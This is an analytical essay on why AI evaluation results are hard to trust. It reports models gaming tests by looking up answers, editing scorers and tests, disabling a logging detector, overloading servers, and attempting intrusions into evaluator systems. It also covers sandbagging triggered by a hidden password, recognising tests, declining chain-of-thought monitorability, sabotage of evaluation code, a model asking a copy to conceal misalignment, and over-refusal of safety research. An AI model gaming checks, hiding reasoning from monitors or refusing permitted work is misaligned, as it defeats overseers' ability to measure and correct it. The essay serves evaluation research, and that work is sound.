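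Some models looked up the answers. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, and in 0.3% of its transcripts a model succeeded by cheating, mostly by finding solutions posted online. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix old bugs in public software. In 0.1% of its transcripts, a model succeeded after reading a later version of the software that already contained the fix.

Cutting off the internet would stop much of this but not all of it. According to NIST's *Background*, another evaluator, Scale AI, found that its models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. But CAISI found that it had left one Cybench answer in a configuration file that the agents could open.

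Other models passed the scorer's check without doing the task or looking up the answer. One model, asked to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, switched off the check instead. This type of cheating produced 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified results. The highest rate, 4.8%, was on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent must use a known vulnerability to cause a particular effect on a server. Several models caused the effect by overloading the server instead, and the scorer did not distinguish between the two methods.

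Hamin and Edelman present these percentages as lower bounds, but most are too small to change an average score much. The cheating matters more for individual tasks, because several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but CAISI never saw a guess succeed. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore reflect a test that was hard to cheat on rather than models that rarely tried.

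The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, July 2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These results don't show that cheating has increased since CAISI's study, because the two institutes counted different things on different tests.

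It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter a lot. But NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more. Both findings could be right, because more capable models are better at cheating when it is the only way to score, but have less need to cheat on ordinary tasks.

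AISI accidentally made one of its own hacking tests impossible by misconfiguring it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Because Hugging Face hosts benchmarks, an evaluator might have assumed that the agents wanted the answers and protected only those, leaving information about the scorer exposed.

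### Changing the scoring code

In ordinary machine-learning work, the program that measures a model's accuracy is often in the same folder as the code the agent is supposed to improve, so an agent that can edit the code can also edit the measuring program.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents do this. They gave an agent a training program, an evaluation program and data for one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in pictures, or judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agent proposed edits, and a test harness applied them, trained the model and evaluated it. The harness also logged which files the training program opened. When the rules protected the evaluation program, the harness took the accuracy from an untouched copy that the agent couldn't reach.

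Atinafu and Cohen tested two ways of cheating, changing the evaluation program and training on the data reserved for the final test. They ran the experiment with no protection, with the original evaluation program used for scoring, with the test data blocked during training, and with both protections. A scripted attacker tried both ways every time. Other agents, which the researchers call natural agents, were told only to improve the result.

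| Protection | Scripted attacker: scorer changed | Scripted attacker: test data used | Natural agents: scorer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Untouched scorer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacker's results come from 120 runs per model under each set of rules, and the natural agents' results come from 240. The natural agents never opened the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control that made no edits, and their detectors never flagged it for cheating.

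The 50% figure calls for caution because it combines two types of natural agent, and the rate would be exactly half if one type always edited the scorer and the other never did. The underlying models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, are also very small by current standards. Any edit to the evaluation program counted as an attempt, regardless of the reason, so some of these agents may have edited it by mistake. The experiment is better evidence about the protections than about how often a leading model would tamper.

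The protections worked by making the edits useless. CAISI's SWE-bench Verified set-up does the same by restoring the original tests before scoring, and CAISI found that several models had edited the tests and gained nothing. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, protecting the scorer lengthened the natural agents' median run by about 25% to 31%, but the control's by only about 2%. Brook could probably accept the longer runs. It would still need to protect the test data separately, as the second row of the table shows.

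### Removing the evidence

Reviewers can count cheating only if it appears in the records. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. An automatic test then scores the new version. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used a tool. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's program wrote to a log whenever it used a tool.

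One version of the agent stopped logging the markers, although it was instructed to leave them alone. This disabled the detector, and the version scored highly without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent during the rewriting. They report that such hacking was more frequent when they left the code visible, so hiding it reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

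The agent may not have been trying to hide anything. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format, which is a common kind of tidying. Another version had improved the logging so that it caught false claims more reliably. The score was misleading whatever the reason for the edit, because the test counted a broken detector as a clean result.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that if a self-improving system can revise the criteria it is judged by, a higher score may only mean that the test now measures something else.

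Brook could guard against a broken detector by regularly feeding it a false claim it should catch. Brook should also have the harness write the log somewhere the agent can't reach. Tamper-evident records, which reveal later changes, wouldn't have helped in the *Darwin Godel Machine* case, because the markers never entered the log.

### How to count a run in which the model cheated

Brook has to decide how to score a run when it catches the agent cheating. Suppose the agent succeeds honestly in 8 of 20 runs, cheats in 6 and fails in 6. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If it counts as success, the score is 14 out of 20, or 70%. If Brook drops the 6 cheating runs, the score is 8 out of 14, or about 57%.

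Which score best measures the agent's honest ability depends on how it would have done in those six runs if it hadn't been able to cheat. The best measure is 40% if it would have failed all six, 70% if it would have succeeded in all six, and 57% if it would have done as well as in the other 14 runs, succeeding in three or four of the six. The last assumption is reasonable if the agent cheats at random, but if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, 57% is too high.

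Now suppose Brook missed cheating in 2 of the 8 runs counted as honest successes. If cheating counts as failure, the correct score is 6 out of 20, or 30%, instead of 40%. If all eight cheating runs are dropped, the correct score is 6 out of 12, or 50%. The 70% score stays the same because it doesn't depend on Brook's ability to spot cheating, but it is also a poor measure of how well the agent repairs software.

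Brook can't count the cheating runs it missed, but it may be able to estimate how many there were. If its review normally catches three out of four cheating runs and it has detected six, there were probably about eight in all. AISI estimated how much its automatic monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already identified. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the examples, which can't include cheating that no reviewer has recognised.

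### The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to make the same choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the effect on the result was much larger. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is defined as the time a skilled person needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. For most tasks, METR estimates the task's length by paying experienced people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

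When METR tested Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal what the hidden tests checked.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
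| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The largest is the easiest to reject, because it counts extracting an answer as equivalent to working it out. It is also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR warns that its measurements are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

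After METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from under two working days to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work, so readers can conclude little from it.

The 11.3-hour estimate looks more credible because it is within the trusted range and its interval is no wider than METR's intervals for some other strong models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tasks gave little evidence of where its ability ended.

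However, the 11.3 hours is too high if METR missed some of the cheating, and too low if Sol could have done some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The interval does not seem to account for either possibility. The 71 hours lies outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the 11.3 hours lies outside the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. A reader who saw only the first row would not know that a different rule could change the estimate so much.

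Brook's largest score was less than twice its smallest, while METR's largest estimate was about 24 times its smallest. This is partly because a time horizon converts differences in success rate into differences in task length. Suppose a model's success rate is 50% on 10-hour tasks and falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. If changing the rule adds 20 points at every length, the 50% mark moves by two doublings, to 40 hours. If the success rate falls by only 5 points per doubling, the same 20 points move the mark to 160 hours.

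METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 shows a milder version of the problem. It fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disallowed the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to find suspicious runs, which several people then check. Its testing process usually takes at least one or two weeks. An evaluator with only a few days might have published the 13-hour estimate in good faith.

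METR's Sol report shows unusually clearly how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating, as OpenAI recommends, because readers can compare all three results. Cedar could ask Brook to report its 64% result in the same way.

METR has since expanded its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. The new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With more long tasks, an estimate should depend less on a handful of runs. METR will still have to decide what to do with runs in which the model cheated.

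### Intent or a badly specified task

Some cheating looks like a misunderstanding. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and partly to reading instructions too permissively. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, even those that acknowledged what they had done often described it as allowed. The evaluator may also be partly responsible. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. When models from different companies exploit the same loophole, as in CVE-Bench, the task is a likely cause.

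Other cases are harder to excuse. AISI saw models consider in their chain of thought whether an action would be cheating and then take it. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A permissive reading of the instructions doesn't explain those incidents. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough to detect. In many of AISI's cases, the models didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether they had misunderstood or cheated deliberately.

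NIST argues that a measurement should be judged by whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model itself intended. This seems right as far as the score goes. A repair that the agent copied from a folder is not evidence that it can repair software, even if it believed the folder was there to help. Counting such runs as successes would also disadvantage models that follow the spirit of their instructions.

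The agent's intent matters more for what Brook should do next. If the task was unclear, Brook can state the rule, close the loophole and repeat the six runs. If the agent then succeeds honestly in four of them, its score is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the original 40% was too low. If it fails all six, 40% was right. If it ignores the new rule and looks for another loophole, that belongs in the report next to the score. The bank's compliance officer would want to know, because an agent that fakes a repair in a test might also fake one in the bank's code.

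But she shouldn't assume it would cheat as often in the bank as in the test. OpenAI estimated that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees' work, Transformer reports. That is far below the 14.1% of AISI's hacking runs in which GPT-5.4 tried to cheat. The figures cover different models and different behaviour, and an employee's coding task seldom has a hidden answer to find.

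Cedar's choice of figure should depend on what it wants to conclude. If it is telling customers how much usable work to expect, 40% is the better figure, since faked repairs are useless to them. If it wants to show that the agent is too weak to be dangerous, 40% could be falsely reassuring, because the agent may have cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Cedar should therefore check whether its argument would still hold at 70%.

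In a hacking test, cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into the evaluator's own systems has failed its task, but it has also hacked a computer that nobody had set up as a target. An evaluator who recorded only the failure would underestimate what the model can do.

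## What does a passed safety test show if the model may have recognised it?

Brook's second report covers whether Alder's agent leaks customer data or plants faults in a bank's code. The agent has little reason to cheat on this test, because it can pass by behaving well. It may behave well because it usually does, or because it has recognised the test and would act differently inside the bank.

If an agent recognises a test, the result is less compromised when the test measures ability than when it measures tendencies. An agent doesn't become better at hacking by realising it is taking a hacking test, so a high score earned without cheating is still good evidence of what it can do. In a test of tendencies, the agent chooses between things it can already do, such as copying a customer file to an outside server or leaving the file alone, so recognising the test may be enough for it to pass.

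A low score on an ability test is less trustworthy than a high one, because the agent can always do worse than its best. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The reassuring result is therefore the suspect one both in tests of dangerous abilities, where it is a low score, and in tests of behaviour, where it is a clean record.

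Bad behaviour can also mislead evaluators when the model has recognised the test. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes that nothing in its environment is real.

### How evaluators look for awareness

Evaluators usually search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, normally using another model to read it. The results depend heavily on the test. According to the GPT-5.6 card, AISI saw signs of awareness in 3.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in one test of research sabotage and 9% in another, while Apollo found them in 16% of its own samples. Apollo's figures for GPT-5.5 also differ between cards. The model's own card reports 22.1%, while its successor's card reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo probably used different tests or a different threshold, so rates from different reports aren't reliably comparable.

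This method misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Evaluators can also ask the model directly whether it is being tested. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.8 to tell tests from real use, it was right 79% of the time. In AISI's sabotage tests, the same model raised the possibility of being tested without prompting in 26.3% of runs in one test and 1.2% in another. Asking prompts the model to consider whether it is in a test, so its answer shows whether it can spot a test when asked, not whether it already suspected one. A model could also hide its awareness by answering wrongly.

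A third method examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than its words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to find a direction inside the model from "test" to "real use". They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

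At each model's best layer, the score correctly ranked a randomly chosen test prompt against a randomly chosen real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models rarely mentioned a test, and a model judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The prompts with the most test-like activations weren't noticeably more likely to produce such remarks. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

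When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the "test" side as it wrote, the judge generally found more awareness in its answers, so the direction is related to what the models say about tests. But their real prompts came from ordinary chats and their test prompts from benchmarks, so the method may partly have detected the style of benchmark questions. A model can recognise a benchmark-style question without concluding that somebody is checking its honesty. Activations may therefore overstate awareness, while the chain of thought understates it.

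### What Apollo found in GPT-5.5

Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 produced a nearly perfect result that is still hard to interpret. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag to avoid the consequences of a high score. According to OpenAI, the model understood that scoring well might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. In one of the tests, it had an incentive to score below 50%.

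GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. According to OpenAI's system card, it scored 100% on two sets of questions, with and without the threat, and 99.6% on the test where it had a reason to score below 50%. Because the questions were so easy for it, deliberate mistakes would have stood out. Apollo reported that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any of these tests, so the tests can catch at least some models.

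However, in 52% of the samples where a high score threatened the model, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. In some samples, the model explicitly called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". In the comparison condition, without the threat, the figure was 0%. The model apparently recognised the test because of the threat, not from the questions alone. This is awkward for evaluators, because a test of whether a model sandbags under threat has to include a threat.

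The other 48% of the samples offer some reassurance. Overall accuracy was 99.6%, so the model answered more than 99% of these samples correctly even if all its mistakes were among them. If it didn't recognise the test in these samples, it resisted the incentive while unaware that it was being checked. But it may have recognised the test without saying so, in which case these samples are no more informative than the rest.

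The same checkpoint lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.5 was faking honesty in every test, though it may have recognised some tests and not others.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its evaluations, concludes overall that there was no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The detailed figures come from OpenAI's card, so readers rely on the developer's summary of an outside evaluator's work. The conclusion is also only comparative, so it would reassure only someone who already trusted the earlier models.

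Apollo has sometimes declined to draw a conclusion, as in February 2026, when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, whose alignment tests METR also doubted. Heidari and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, in which an outside evaluator thought the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

Recognising a test doesn't always help a model pass it. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in roughly 70% of samples. A model that guesses wrongly can't tailor its behaviour very precisely to the test, but it could still pass many safety tests by behaving as well as it can, whatever they measure.

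### Finding a model that underperforms on purpose

Apollo knew that GPT-5.5 could answer its questions. An evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous doesn't know the answer beforehand, and has to work out whether a model that fails is unable or unwilling to do the task.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to test how well people can detect models that deliberately underperform. A red team drawn from AISI and its partners prepared five models. It trained two of them to imitate a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a hidden password. One underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and the other only on hacking puzzles. The second model's password was the number of spaces indenting the description of its tools. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them suspicious habits, such as using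 too many double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

The deliberate mistakes looked ordinary. Asked how many musical instruments were on a list, one of the sandbagging models answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct answer, with it. It had learned its mistakes from a model that wasn't making them on purpose.

A blue team studied the models without knowing which were which. It had 160 working hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

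| Result | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbaggers caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Harmless models cleared | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would give two or three right answers on average. After the first phase, the blue team wrote that only one of the five models was fit for release, and that model was a sandbagger. The harmless models' odd habits had made them look suspicious. These habits also misled the deception detector that the team ran on the models' activations, although it correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers.

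Training was more useful, since a single correct demonstration of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it. The blue team caught one of them this way but ran out of time before trying it on the hacking puzzles, where it would probably have exposed the other. But training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

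An evaluator measuring an ability may not need that proof. If Alder lets Brook train a copy of the agent on a few worked examples, Brook can report the higher score, whatever caused the earlier, lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but it doesn't work for Brook's second report, because training the agent on examples of protecting customer data would change the tendency Brook is trying to measure.

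"One in two" is not a reliable estimate of how often evaluators catch sandbagging. The study tested only one blue team on ten models, five of them in an easier practice round where reading transcripts mostly worked. The red team also trained sandbagging into the models directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might resist training in ways these models didn't.

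### How far a pass should change a reader's mind

If the compliance officer starts with a 10% suspicion that Alder's agent is misaligned, she would expect 100 of 1,000 such agents to be misaligned. If an aligned agent passes Brook's test 95% of the time, 855 of the 900 aligned agents pass. If a misaligned agent passes 20% of the time, 20 of the 100 misaligned agents pass. So 20 of the 875 agents that pass are misaligned, and a pass should lower her suspicion from 10% to about 2.3%.

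If the misaligned agents instead recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, then 90 of the 945 agents that pass are misaligned, or about 9.5%. The officer has learned almost nothing, although Brook's report would have the same wording.

| Chance that a misaligned agent passes | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
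| 95% | 10% | 10% |

The second row is roughly what she would get if a misaligned agent recognised the test half the time. In the last row, misaligned and aligned agents pass equally often, so the result can't change her mind.

A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 made essentially this objection, asking whether the card would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive. The question is worth asking of any such document, because developers rarely estimate how often a misaligned model would pass their tests. But the model in the last row is good enough at deception to pass as often as an honest one. Anthropic staff replied that Opus 4 probably couldn't do that without some of its scheming appearing in its chain of thought. That answer was reasonable for a fairly weak model, but it becomes less convincing as models get stronger.

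The same critic also worried about testing during training. If a developer tests one checkpoint after another, adjusts the training whenever a model fails and releases the first that passes, it selects for passing. Suppose a misaligned agent has an independent 20% chance of passing each test and Alder makes up to five attempts. The agent then has about a 67% chance of passing at least once, and an aligned agent almost certainly will. A pass therefore lowers the officer's suspicion only to about 7%, compared with 2.3% after a pass on a single attempt.

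This calculation assumes that Alder's adjustments never make a misaligned agent aligned. If they often do, repeated testing is how Alder improves its product. Anthropic staff also said they had mostly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave, which is harder to train against than a fixed list of questions. They conceded that a developer could still keep adjusting a model until the developer's best searches found nothing.

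Brook could help by keeping some situations back and running them only on the final version. If the agent fails and Alder uses those results to retrain it, Brook will need new situations. The report should also state how many earlier versions failed.

### Tests that look more like real work

Evaluators can try to make a test harder to recognise. AISI built a set-up in which an AI coding agent works through realistic tasks, then asked several models to tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use, which they did little better than chance. None of the four models tested on AISI's tasks sabotaged any safety research, though two of them often refused to help with it. This is stronger evidence than the same result would be on a test that models could easily recognise. However, Opus 4.8's later score of 79% suggests that a test may not stay convincing for long.

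OpenAI instead uses what it calls deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real conversations that users had with an older one, while another model imitates the responses of any software tools. OpenAI says that its models very rarely reason about grading in these simulations. Using this method, OpenAI also found that in simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5.

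The simulations aren't perfect copies. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. A bigger limitation is that old conversations contain only the opportunities that models have already had. If Alder's agent would steal money only after a bank had given it control of payments, replaying bug fixes won't reveal that.

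Researchers can also suppress the recognition inside the model. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, the model became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, deceive people unprompted and leave out important information. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But suppressing one meaningless pattern of activations reduced its remarks about tests roughly as much, so part of the change may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its awareness.

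### When visible misbehaviour disappears

METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring and its policy of not training against the chain of thought. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

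The first step assumes that a model would be as careless about a serious plan as about a programming test. It might be more careful with the serious plan, just as a person who openly takes pens from the office may still take care to hide an embezzlement.

How a model behaves is a separate question from how well anyone can see that behaviour. Open cheating is bad behaviour, but it shows that evaluators can see at least some of what the model does wrong. When the cheating stops, a reader should feel better about the model's behaviour and less sure that evaluators can see it. This distinction mostly resolves the problem that the second step seems to create, where no result could reassure anyone because misbehaviour is bad and its absence is suspicious.

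Suppose Alder retrains an agent that used to cheat. Before seeing any results, Brook thinks there is a 70% chance that the training worked, a 20% chance that the agent has learned to hide its cheating and a 10% chance that nothing has changed. Brook then sees no cheating, which rules out the last possibility and makes both of the others more likely. The chance that the training worked rises to about 78%, and the chance that the agent is hiding its cheating to about 22%.

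A clean result can be reassuring, but it is stronger evidence when the evaluator can show that hidden misbehaviour would have been detected. Alder could train a copy of the agent to cheat secretly and check whether its monitors catch the copy. It could also show that the agent itself stopped cheating in replayed real work as well as in obvious tests. METR argues that no ordinary evaluation before release can settle the matter, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

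There is already some reason to take the 20% seriously. In July 2026 Apollo published a paper on whether, as their visible misbehaviour declines, models are becoming aligned or only better at doing what they think a grader rewards. Apollo found that the reinforcement learning used on real products increases the tendency to do what seems to be rewarded.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, fits METR's description closely. Drawing on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in what appears to be the same test, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded at least half the time. The fall is so large that something real must have changed, but a reader can't tell from this evidence alone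 how much of the change would survive outside a test. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what can be learned from its alignment tests.

### What the chain of thought can still show

Much of this depends on whether a model writes down its thinking. Reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened in the attack on Hugging Face, according to an expert in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

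The chain of thought has often revealed more than the model's messages to users. AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol partway through research that somebody had already begun to sabotage, and the model actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but didn't disclose it to the user. In another AISI test, monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could also read its reasoning.

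Models have also been bad at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI gave Sol instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and it complied in only 1.3% of cases when the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. AISI estimated that without written reasoning, Sol could solve maths problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. A long and complicated plot would therefore probably have left traces. But a model could easily act on a thought as short as "this looks like a test, so leave the file alone" without writing it down.

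The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this to mean that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra hiding a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That is somewhat reassuring about elaborate plots, but less so about recognising a test, which needs very little reasoning.

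The cause of the decline is disputed. Astra's design passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, which might let it do more of its thinking unseen. OpenAI says this design explains little or none of the decline, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, expresses doubt about that claim. Forkast reports that monitoring only the model's actions works better for Astra than for Sol. Such monitoring may catch an agent sending a file to the wrong place, but it can't show why the agent got a question wrong, so it is a poor substitute when the worry is sandbagging.

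A chain of thought that reveals a plan to deceive is still strong evidence, because a model has little reason to invent one. Silence is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the model writes down such thoughts when it has them. Suppose Brook thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent recognised a particular situation as a test, and its chain of thought doesn't mention being tested. If the agent mentions 80% of the tests it recognises, the chance that it recognised this one falls to about 17%. If it mentions only 20%, the chance falls only to about 44%.

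Brook could roughly estimate that percentage by giving the agent 100 situations that are obviously tests and counting how often it remarks on them. The estimate would probably be too high for subtler tests, and for an agent that had a reason to keep quiet.

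## What changes when models build, grade and write up the evaluation?

Brook has a dozen staff and little time, so it would probably have a model, perhaps Alder's own agent, do much of the work of writing those 100 obvious tests, running them and counting the agent's remarks. Evaluators now use models to write test code, invent test situations, grade answers, summarise transcripts and draft reports. A model that helps run an evaluation already has the evaluator's permission to change things, so unlike an agent being tested, it would not have to get past the evaluator's barriers to tamper with a test.

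### Writing the test code

Suppose Brook's scorer crashes on 30 of the 500 repair runs, and a model fixes it by counting every crash as a failed repair. If the agent succeeded in 64% of the other 470 runs, its overall score falls to about 60%. Counting the crashes as successes would have raised it to about 66%. Both versions run without an error message, and a model could write either one just to stop the crashes. A misaligned model could deliberately choose the version that makes a dangerous agent look weak.

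Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It added that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

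Anthropic gave two reasons for believing that the risk was not significant this time. It thought models trained under its current practices were "unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is circular to the extent that the search for those goals ran on code the model had repaired. But METR (2026) noted that the search also included external testing, and outside testers presumably ran their own code. The first reason doesn't depend on the repaired code, so the conclusion was probably right for this model.

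However, both reasons for reassurance concern only misaligned goals. An aligned model might still introduce ordinary bugs when everybody is in a hurry, and such bugs are probably much more common.

Anthropic also tested whether its models would sabotage code of this kind. It asked them to write a classifier, a program that raises an alarm on certain inputs, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the classifier's purpose. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the classifier. The older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time, in one case by "setting an impossibly high bar" so that the program appeared to work but would hardly ever raise an alarm. An evaluator who saw so few alarms could easily conclude that there was little to detect.

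Anthropic admits that the scenario was contrived, so a model might have recognised it as a test. It also gave Opus 4.6 a random sample of 9,000 past coding requests from its staff and flagged no sabotage. If its review would have caught every case, this suggests a sabotage rate below about one in 3,000.

The remaining human check is code review, which is in short supply. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Brook's reviewers could start with the few dozen lines that determine what counts as a success and which runs to discard, since a mistake there directly changes the result.

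### Inventing the situations

For its safety test, Brook needs 300 situations in which the agent could leak data. A model can write them in an afternoon, but some will probably be broken. Anthropic found that when Opus 4.6 got stuck and came to believe its environment was faulty, it sometimes considered whether it was in a test. This happened, for example, when it was told to use a database that nobody had set up. A carelessly written situation can therefore reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

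Models also play the users in some tests. To test whether its models would help with fake science, Anthropic had a model imitate users ranging from a curious amateur to somebody planning academic fraud. Anthropic told the imitator not to contribute new ideas or do any of the work. Without that instruction, the imitator might have helped produce a fraudulent paper, and the test would have measured both models.

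Sometimes a model won't help to build a good test. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests to assist with AI safety research, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. In one case, the user wanted a program that would make test prompts harder to distinguish from real ones. Opus 4.6 declined because it thought this would defeat safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them. Its activations suggested that it really believed the request was harmful and wasn't inventing an excuse. Brook can at least see an open refusal, but might not notice if a model with the same misunderstanding wrote milder test situations instead.

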